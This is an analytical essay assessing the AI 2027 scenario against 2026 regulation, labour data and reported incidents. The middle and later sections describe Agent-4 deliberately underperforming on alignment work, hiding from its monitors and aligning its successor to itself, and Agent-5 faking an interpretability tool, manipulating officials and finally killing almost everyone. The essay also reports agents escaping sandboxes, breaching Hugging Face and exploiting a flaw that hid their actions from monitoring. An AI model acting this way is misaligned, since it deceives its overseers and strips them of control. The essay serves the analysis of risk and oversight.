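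California requires quarterly summaries of a company's risk assessments. OpenBrain's summaries would mainly reveal what the company thought of the danger. The EU's code calls for a description of how a company has used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An honest description from OpenBrain would reveal that Agent-2 was generating training data and doing research for its successor. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither California nor the EU specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose.

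Charnock and colleagues propose a more exact list. A company would report how its internal models score on tests of AI research, how long they work without human direction, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also report whether it had tried to make its models fool their monitors. It would update the test scores after every major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. In June 2027, four months before the leak, honest answers from OpenBrain would show that AIs were doing most of its research.

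Such reports could also speed up the race. If a company publicly disclosed that it was moving chips from customers to internal research, its rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside auditors. That is sensible, though the public would then have to rely on people who may not be free to speak.

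A reporting schedule that works today would also be too slow for the events of AI 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the rules use fixed criteria, while companies can change their internal systems continuously. In the scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day. A quarterly summary for July to September 2027 would cover about seven years of ordinary algorithmic progress and reach the regulator after Agent-4 had begun to work against its developers.

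Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would not have to wait for a report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An earlier, smaller arrangement suggests that it could help. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

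An evaluator with full access to OpenBrain in September 2027 could have seen the safety team's evidence when the team did. The value of the pledge depends on whether evaluators may warn a regulator or the public about what they find, so that the public does not have to depend on a leak. If they must keep it confidential, they only join the small group that already knows. OpenBrain's group includes five officials from the AI Safety Institute from the start, yet Congress hears nothing until October.

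In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo makes the more drastic proposal that companies give the public access to the advanced models they currently keep for internal use. He expects companies to dislike the idea, according to the Croatian news site tportal. Public access would let many more people test a company's claims, but it would also make dangerous abilities available to criminals. Companies could reduce that danger by blocking those abilities, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and outsiders could still study how the model behaves in ordinary work. But outsiders would learn less about how it behaves without safeguards and with access to the company's own systems, which is how OpenBrain uses Agent-4.

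## Jobs, the economy and public opinion before superintelligence

Because OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, most workers in the story compete with much weaker ones. AI 2027 therefore predicts that AI will become very unpopular well before it causes mass unemployment.

By late 2026 in *AI 2027*, most people no longer expect the hype to blow over, but they disagree about whether AI will matter more than smartphones or more than fire. The AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, so junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their output earn a lot of money. After OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and nearly every white-collar profession has several credible startups promising to "disrupt" it.

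| Date in the story | Jobs and markets | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | US stock market up 30% for the year; turmoil for junior software engineers | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| July 2027 | Almost no hiring of new programmers | OpenBrain's net approval is −35%; 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
| August 2027 | Stock market in a historic boom | Net approval is falling towards −40% |
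| October 2027 | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is up one point in a year | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem |

In July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. The company is unpopular even though its product is very useful, both at work and for fun. Video games now have lifelike characters to talk to, and the Americans who count an AI as a close friend are mostly young. In October, even after the leak, only 20% call AI the top problem. This is compatible with the high disapproval in July, since someone can dislike OpenBrain and still care more about prices or a war.

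None of the five research supplements covers employment or public opinion, so the scenario's figures on these subjects are supported by less research than its figures on computing power. AI Futures Project also doesn't plan to check the employment and opinion figures closely. When it graded the 2025 predictions, it said it would next track the speed-up of AI research, company revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks, and other benchmarks.

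### Why most people keep their jobs until late 2027

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that programmers would be among the first to lose their jobs, perhaps along with call centre workers, because AI companies are concentrating on coding. He agreed with Douthat that most jobs would be safe for 18 months. But he expects that once a company has automated programming, it will need little time to automate many other kinds of work.

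OpenBrain's secrecy then delays AI's effect on everyone else. In May 2027, the President's advisers wonder whether AI will cause an economic crisis, but the country still has "some breathing room before any job loss" because the models are unreleased. Agent-3-mini goes on sale only about three months before the leak about Agent-4. Most people would notice job losses before any other effect of AI, but in the story these losses become serious only when the research race is nearly over.

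### A quarter of remote jobs, one point of unemployment

A rough calculation shows that both figures for October 2027 can be true, but only if most of the people in the affected quarter of remote jobs find something else to do. The figures look inconsistent because that many jobs represents a lot of people.

In November 2026 the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people, or 4.0% of the labour force, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects official figures. This implies a labour force of about 172 million people (6.9 million ÷ 0.04), of whom about 166 million had jobs. Each extra percentage point of unemployment is therefore about 1.7 million people. *AI 2027* does not give the share of jobs that were remote in 2024, so the table uses three possible values.

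| Remote jobs as a share of all jobs | Jobs that AI takes over | Extra unemployed | People who must find other work or stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 million | 1.7 million | 2.4 million (58%) |
| 20% | 8.3 million | 1.7 million | 6.6 million (79%) |
| 35% | 14.5 million | 1.7 million | 12.8 million (88%) |

On the middle assumption, 6.6 million people need other work, or about 190,000 a month over the 34 months from January 2025 to October 2027. For comparison, Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) gives average job growth of 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, and 86,000 a month from January to October 2026. Those are net figures, and employers hire far more people every month to replace the ones who leave. So the economy could probably absorb 190,000 people a month, but not the 2.2 million a month who would need other work if all the losses fell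 in the three months after Agent-3-mini's release.

The unemployment rate can also leave out much of the damage. A company can replace people with AI as they retire or resign, without dismissing anyone. This mainly hurts young people looking for a first job, and those who give up looking do not count as unemployed.

The source of new jobs is less clear. In the usual account of automation, as Kokotajlo and Douthat discussed it, a company that replaces workers with machines can lower its prices, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Kokotajlo thinks AGI would prevent the last step, because it could do the new jobs too. In the story, this is already starting in July 2027, since Agent-3-mini is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. A bookkeeper who loses her job to it and retrains for other desk work may soon lose that job too. She would be safer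 managing AIs or doing physical work. A one-point increase is therefore believable for October 2027, but it would probably soon grow.

### The American economy at the end of 2026

Employment figures show no sign of mass displacement so far. Unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). First-time claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions lowered the figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

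Such weak hiring can coexist with falling unemployment because the workforce is shrinking. Older workers are retiring faster, and the Trump administration is restricting immigration. Economists estimate that zero to 40,000 new jobs a month are now enough to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. Keeping unemployment steady therefore takes at least 1.3 million fewer new jobs a year than it did in 2024. This makes the scenario's combination of many automated jobs and little extra unemployment easier to reach than when the authors wrote the scenario.

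AI is also creating some jobs, as it does in the story. Construction companies added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, after cutting 4,000 in 2025, and factories added 101,000 after cutting 113,000. Hindustan Times attributes part of this growth to the building of datacentres. But even if AI had created all 196,000 jobs, they would employ only 3% of the 6.6 million people in the middle row of the table.

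The position of young people fits the scenario better. The Straits Times describes them as "virtually" locked out of the labour market. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, the most in nearly two and a half years, and economists think a smaller workforce and uncertainty, some of it about AI, are keeping companies from filling them. However, the war with Iran adds to that uncertainty, and hiring was already very weak in 2025, when Donald Trump's changing trade policies discouraged companies from hiring. A general figure for young workers can't separate these causes, so researchers would need to compare young people in jobs that AI can do with those in jobs that it can't.

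The prediction that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026 looks clearly wrong. On 3 December the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up 8.2% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026). It would have to rise another 20% in four weeks to end the year up 30%. Its highest point of 2026, 7,844.52 according to finanzen.net's *Freundlicher Handel in New York* (2026), was only about 15% above where it started the year.

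In the story, OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that make the best use of AI lead the market, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq actually gained 6.6% while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, gained 12%. AI stocks fell in November on worries that their boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Share prices also depend on other factors, such as interest rates, which economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise in December. This difference from the story is therefore weak evidence about how capable the models are, but it suggests that investors are less convinced of AI's importance than they are in the story.

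The authors could reply that events are running behind the scenario's schedule. At 65% to 90% of its pace, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 cover 13 to 18 months of the story, which puts the real world between May and October 2026 in the scenario, just before AI "takes some jobs". This is fair, but they measured the pace mostly from computing power, money and coding ability, and hiring and share prices need not follow it. A forecast also becomes hard to refute if its dates can always move back. The unemployment forecast is at least easy to test. The rate was 4.1% in October 2026, so the scenario as written implies about 5.1% in October 2027.

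### Whether employers would adopt AI this quickly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the large economic and social effects of AI will come slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which criminals will reoffend. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because a complex system can do well in testing and then fail in use. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation also slows adoption.

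They also question how much people use the newest AI. In August 2024, within two years of generative AI reaching the mass market, 40% of American adults used it, compared with only 20% for personal computers after three years. But a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and most people used AI infrequently. Its use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

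*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replies that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, not the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

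Their stronger argument is that the plot only requires three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies earlier than the authors had expected. In the story, it doesn't begin contracting directly with OpenBrain until late 2026. The authors concede that factories will be slower to change.

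This defends the research race well, since the race could go ahead even if the rest of the economy hardly used AI, but it supports the forecast about jobs much less. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT is still a doctor, so the 76% could rise to 100% without anyone losing a job. Employees can also start using chatbots on their own, but replacing them with chatbots is their employer's decision, which again requires the meetings and the contract.

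The productivity estimate roughly indicates how fast AI's share of work would have to grow for the job forecast to come true. If a fifth of all jobs are remote, the forecast implies that AI does about 5% of all jobs in October 2027. If the productivity gain of August 2024 roughly equals the share of labour that AI was saving, that share would have to double every 7 to 15 months to reach 5% by then. This is fast but not absurd, given that Claude Code's revenue grew fivefold in about five months. But the early savings came from speeding up parts of people's work, and doing someone's whole job reliably is much harder.

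### Whether the public would wait until October

If employers did adopt AI that quickly, the political reaction might come sooner and be stronger than in the story. Under the middle assumption, AI takes over more than eight million jobs by October 2027. Many of those workers would earn less in their next job even if they found one quickly. Yet in the story, a leaked memo about misalignment, rather than job losses, sets off a massive backlash.

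Kokotajlo told Douthat that people who lose their jobs will protest, and that companies and governments will then "buy them off with handouts". In the story, the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance in August 2027 and points to the booming stock market. It knows that the public dislikes AI but puts the race with China first. The authors do not expect Congress to stop OpenBrain either, because they consider Congress too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President.

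Douthat suggested that people are bad at regulating against problems they have not yet experienced in a big way, and Kokotajlo largely agreed. This helps explain why nobody stops an AI takeover in advance, but it counts against the scenario's account of jobs. Losing work to a machine is a familiar harm, and voters would not need to believe in superintelligence to demand action.

A law protecting jobs might not slow AI research. If Congress banned companies from replacing workers with AI, OpenBrain would sell less of Agent-3-mini and could use the spare chips for Agent-4. Lower sales would eventually make it harder to pay for new datacentres, but the race ends within months, too soon for that to matter.

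At the end of 2026 Americans were also worried about the high cost of living and petrol prices driven up by the war with Iran, according to Hindustan Times. But politicians were already paying attention to the AI industry. On 3 December senators put tough questions to the head of Nvidia, and the government warned of a "significant threat", discovered by AI companies, that could make the internet less safe, according to La Nación. The warning concerned security, so it is weak evidence of how voters would respond to losing their jobs. Slow adoption of AI would also delay that response, because fewer people would have a reason to protest.

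Much depends on when the disruption falls relative to elections. In the original story it falls between the congressional elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028, so voters cannot vote anyone in Washington out before superintelligence arrives. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the leak about Agent-4 would come in August 2028, during the presidential campaign. At 65%, OpenBrain would release Agent-3-mini around September 2028, only weeks before the vote, and superintelligence would arrive under the next President. Superintelligence would still arrive well before the election only towards the upper end of the authors' range; at 90%, it would come in April 2028.

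## Agent-4 is caught, and a committee votes

In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them. Their memo turns the public against the company. Which of the two endings follows depends on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

### How Agent-4 gets its goals

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, check whether that worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align the next model. The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 does not plot against the company, but it aims for results that look good to OpenBrain, whether or not they are good. It flatters users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull experiments look exciting. Early in its training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer over time, but the researchers cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just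 better at lying. The check is therefore inconclusive, but OpenBrain still uses Agent-3 to help align the next model.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more training. Most of this rewards it for succeeding at long and varied tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but only reliably where a grader can check the answer. An appendix describes how such training could change a model that had first learned to think of itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant:

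- The meaning of a principle can shift. The model may decide that a convenient turn of phrase isn't dishonest, or that a claim is not a lie if it is unsure whether the claim is true.
- The balance between principles can shift, so that the model thinks it may lie when a task requires it.
- A means can become an end. Information, resources and people's approval help with almost any task, so the model learns to seek them in order to be helpful. Reasoning through that connection every time uses up computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit.

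By September, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It treats the Spec as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations, complying when necessary. It cares about what humans want roughly as much as most humans care about what insects want, although AI 2027 says a real system might well care about people to some extent. A single copy doesn't mind if OpenBrain switches it off, because that happens constantly in research. But the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself, as companies and bureaucracies do.

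### Whether training would produce such goals

Nothing in this process forces a model to want power. A model that sincerely followed the Spec would also do well in training, so training could produce that model instead. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) raises this objection and answers it with an experiment. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. "Find the cheese" and "go to the top right corner, then find the cheese" had earned the same score in training, and the network had learned the second.

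He also argues that following the Spec will not always score as well as the alternatives. For example, if the Spec requires models to refuse to take part in unethical schemes, a model that takes this seriously will spend time considering whether each task is part of one, and will sometimes refuse. It will finish fewer tasks than a model that reads the rule loosely, so training will favour the loose reading.

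Three of the authors estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent in explaining the behaviour of a model like Agent-3. Several kinds can matter at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
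| Getting rewarded | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Estimates in AI 2027 vary widely from author to author, and Lifland gives the Spec a fair chance. His 50% for goals like knowledge and power is compatible with the 10% or 20% he gives Agent-4's particular goals, because the table only shows the probability that goals of that kind would matter.

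The maze experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it does. The researchers could have prevented the mistake by moving the cheese around during training. OpenBrain cannot fix dishonesty this way, because its graders often cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. AI 2027 therefore makes a good case that training would produce a model that deceives people to succeed at its tasks, but a weaker case that the model would come to want power for its own sake.

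A model might also have ambitious goals but refuse to lie in pursuit of them. In the comments on *What goals will AIs have?*, a draft of the same forecast, participants discuss whether such principles would restrain an AI. One calls the question important but thinks it will be easier to answer once researchers have ruled out some possible goals. The question matters a lot to the story, because an Agent-4 with a firm rule against deception would have told OpenBrain what it wanted.

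### Why Agent-4 does not escape

Agent-4 stays in its datacentre, rather than breaking out as the AI often did in earlier accounts of AI takeover, because it expects to get more by waiting. As long as Agent-4 looks aligned, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but an Agent-5 that did so would have no reason to protect what Agent-4 cares about, so Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself.

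In the meantime, Agent-4 does most of its work properly. It has a trained impulse to solve whatever problem it gets, and people would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. It deliberately does poor work only on the small share of alignment research that might succeed or expose it, and on research that would lead to its replacement by a model it does not control.

*AI 2027* considers this more likely than an escape, but gives reasons for doubt in a footnote to its PDF edition. Aligning a successor might be too difficult even for Agent-4. An escape might do it little harm, because a company in a hurry could respond with fixes that don't work. Copies outside the datacentre could also act faster, without waiting for human approval.

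### The warning signs, the memo and the leak

OpenBrain puts Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. But when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly and that the noise disrupted this. Probes, which look for known patterns in a model's internal activity, also indicate that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

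The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned models to test its methods, which do not reliably detect or correct the misalignment. None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, because the probes often give false alarms and the experiment shows only that OpenBrain could miss a scheming model.

The team sets out its concerns in an internal memo and asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team has done more tests. It wants to bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. But Agent-4 now runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

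Copies of Agent-3 still read all the code that Agent-4 writes. According to a footnote, if monitoring Agent-4 took a tenth as much computing power as running it, 1% of OpenBrain's computing power would be enough to check a tenth of what Agent-4 does. That is correct only if Agent-4 uses all of the company's computing power. If it used 6%, as the copies of Agent-3 did in June, the same 1% would be enough to check everything. Monitoring is difficult because Agent-4 is much cleverer than its monitors and knows what looks good to them.

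The company's leaders are interested in the safety team's proposal but do not act on it. In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which reports that a secret AI is "out of control" and lists its abilities, which include helping with biological weapons. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House, already nervous about the pace of progress, also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It expands the government's contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, made up of several officials and OpenBrain's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest. The slowdown ending makes it more pressing to ask whether such a committee should have this much power.

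### The committee's choice

The concerned researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. They warn that if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance that AI will take over. They can also cite their experiment with misaligned models, which suggests that more training would not reliably fix the problem.

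Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if Agent-4 is misaligned, they think it could do little while Agent-3 monitors it in secure datacentres. DeepCent is two months behind, and slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

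The compromise is the weakest of these positions. If training can teach a misaligned model to pass the tests, extra training may remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Losing those signs would also make the next committee decision harder, because there would be less evidence.

The argument about China is stronger, but it assumes that OpenBrain controls Agent-4. If it doesn't, America would not be in charge even if it kept the lead. As a rough illustration, suppose that pausing would remove the danger from Agent-4 but certainly hand the lead to China, and that the committee considers a Chinese lead a quarter as bad as an AI takeover. Pausing is then the better choice if continuing carries more than a 25% chance of takeover. A member who thinks a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as a takeover needs much stronger evidence against Agent-4. So does a member who expects DeepCent's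 AI to be misaligned, because a pause would then only change which AI takes over.

Nobody in the story seems to consider how much of its lead OpenBrain would lose in a short pause. At its current pace, DeepCent would need two to five months to catch up, so OpenBrain could spend a month on tests and still be ahead. The tests might not establish Agent-4's goals, but pausing to run them would be a more cautious compromise than the chief executive's.

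### Two members change sides

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two of the ten members would have to change their votes to reverse the decision, since a single change would produce a 5–5 tie.

*AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak comes before the story divides, so the members face the same pressure in both endings. The scenario does not say which two change their minds, or why. Its authors seem to believe that competition and the way companies train AI make it likely that people will face a dangerous choice like this one, but that they could still decide either way. On AXRP, Lifland said the second ending was partly meant to show which decisions separate success from failure.

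The close vote can make a good outcome look more likely than the authors think it is. They consider the race ending more plausible, and a footnote says that Agent-4's scheming might very well go unnoticed. Agent-4 is better than humans at AI research, the leading company may put less effort into looking, and a misaligned AI might need very little sabotage to align its successor to itself. The committee votes only if OpenBrain notices the scheming, so a 40% chance of catching Agent-4 in time and an even chance in the vote, for example, would give only a 20% chance of a slowdown.

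### The attack on Hugging Face

Real AI agents acted against their developer's wishes more than a year before Agent-4 does in the story. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

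METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

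This fits the first half of AI 2027's argument well. The agents had a task with a score, and they broke rules and breached an outside company's security while pursuing something connected with that score. But METR's finding gives no sign of a long-term plan like Agent-4's. An AI that wanted to win OpenAI's trust and design its own successor would have had good reason not to attack a well-known company. The agents were closer to Agent-3, which is misaligned but does not plot against its developer, although it never does anything this drastic in the story.

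In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were already working together on something nobody had asked them to do, so in this respect reality was ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 describes Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, as mostly aligned, and says that large organisations of its copies are not very effective. METR could examine the real agents' reasoning as well as their actions, whereas OpenBrain's staff cannot read Agent-4's neuralese.

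Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore learned about misbehaving AI from repeated disclosures, many months before the date of the scenario's leaked memo.

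### Companies that paused

OpenBrain's leaders find it very hard to pause because a rival is two months behind. In reality, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, although their rivals were at least as close.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
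| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside groups, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days, until 1 October |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the first of these pauses to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. The September pause followed another breach, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

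At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the closest a company has come to acting on the kind of evidence in OpenBrain's memo. But OpenBrain never planned to sell Agent-4, and its committee votes on whether to keep using the model internally, which shelving a release would not decide.

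The September pause did cover internal use, but it was short, and it set the company back much less than it would have in the story. At the scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for 2026, a company that stops for 11 days loses about 17 days of ordinary algorithmic progress. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, it would lose a year and a half. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will stop for a while after a visible security failure. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do when stopping would set it back this far and the signs of a problem are only circumstantial.

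Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies, including a staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed admitting outside evaluators, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators, which does not slow anything down unless the company acts on what they find. Altman publicly agreed that the pace had to be managed, while Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Unlike Amodei and Altman, OpenBrain's chief executive in the scenario steers his committee towards carrying on.

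### Training resumes

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026 and announced this on 23 October. It had first used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its own restricted environments. They found several, including ways to reach the internet and to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

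OpenBrain has trouble controlling Agent-4 partly because it also uses its AI to find holes in the company's security. This works as long as the agents report everything they find. A model like Agent-4 could leave a weakness out of its reports, and OpenBrain would then need another way to find it.

Outside evaluation is one such way. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of a trial review they had done of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but The Straits Times reported that neither group had verified the fixes.

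## The race ending

After the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain modifies the Spec and briefly retrains the model with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain's leaders conclude that they have dealt with the danger. But Agent-4 still has the same goals and now hides them more carefully. In the rest of *AI 2027*'s race ending, people lose control in stages, and until the last stage they willingly give the AIs each new power.

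### From the vote to mid-2030

Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. This means gathering power and removing threats so that Agent-4's copies can keep growing and doing research. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. In AI research, each copy of Agent-5 is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist, and 400,000 copies share one memory.

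Agent-5 has read the company's messages and emails, so it knows what would alarm the Oversight Committee and what would reassure it. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool that passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Older models monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up with it, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain sees little sense in paying more for a less intelligent AI. In the same month, the President turns down China's offer of a pause.

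By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and almost all do so for hours every day. It gives them excellent advice and quietly brokers favours between them. It could perhaps seize power already, but people might still manage to switch it off, and it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, compared with what it hopes to gain in space. In the story, this is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

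In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AIs plan the factories and the usual regulations do not apply. Displaced workers build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

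In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, an AI that supposedly wants everyone to flourish but actually serves the goals of the AIs that designed it. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without trouble. By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of room and starts to expand into the areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in a biological attack. It keeps scans of the victims' brains and covers the Earth with laboratories and datacentres. It also creates humanlike creatures that look at its results all day and approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives that Agent-4 acquired in training.

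### Whether Agent-4 could choose its successor's goals

Agent-4 starts with little more knowledge than its developers of how to shape an AI's goals, but with far more labour. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, which gives them the thinking time of 18 million people. OpenBrain has only its ten alignment researchers and copies of Agent-3, whose judgement the researchers cannot trust.

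An appendix describes how Agent-4 might succeed through interpretability research. It would study huge numbers of tiny networks and replace them with simpler programs that do the same job. It would then test which methods still work on larger networks and apply those to itself. The result is Agent-5, in which much of the network has been rewritten as long but readable code.

The rewriting also makes the model more capable. Ordinary training makes many small adjustments and can get stuck where no small adjustment helps, but a designer who understands the network can make a large change. For example, language models do arithmetic with a jumble of rules of thumb, and an AI that understood them could replace them with a perfect calculator.

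Agent-4's own wishes also conflict, and it does not know which of them are its real goals. It avoids the question by having Agent-5 protect it and leaving the details for later. This is risky, since Agent-5 has to decide what being safe means for Agent-4, and Agent-4 might not like the answer. But humans would gain little from a mistake here, because an Agent-5 that betrayed Agent-4 would still not follow the Spec. They would gain more if Agent-4 realised in advance that it could not control its successor, because it would then have a reason to delay Agent-5 or even warn OpenBrain about it.

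### Whether officials would trust Agent-5

Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, only very well, and AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. According to the scenario, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this work than a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee already believes the AI is safe, nothing bad has happened since the vote, and China is close behind.

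AIs are already better persuaders than that, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

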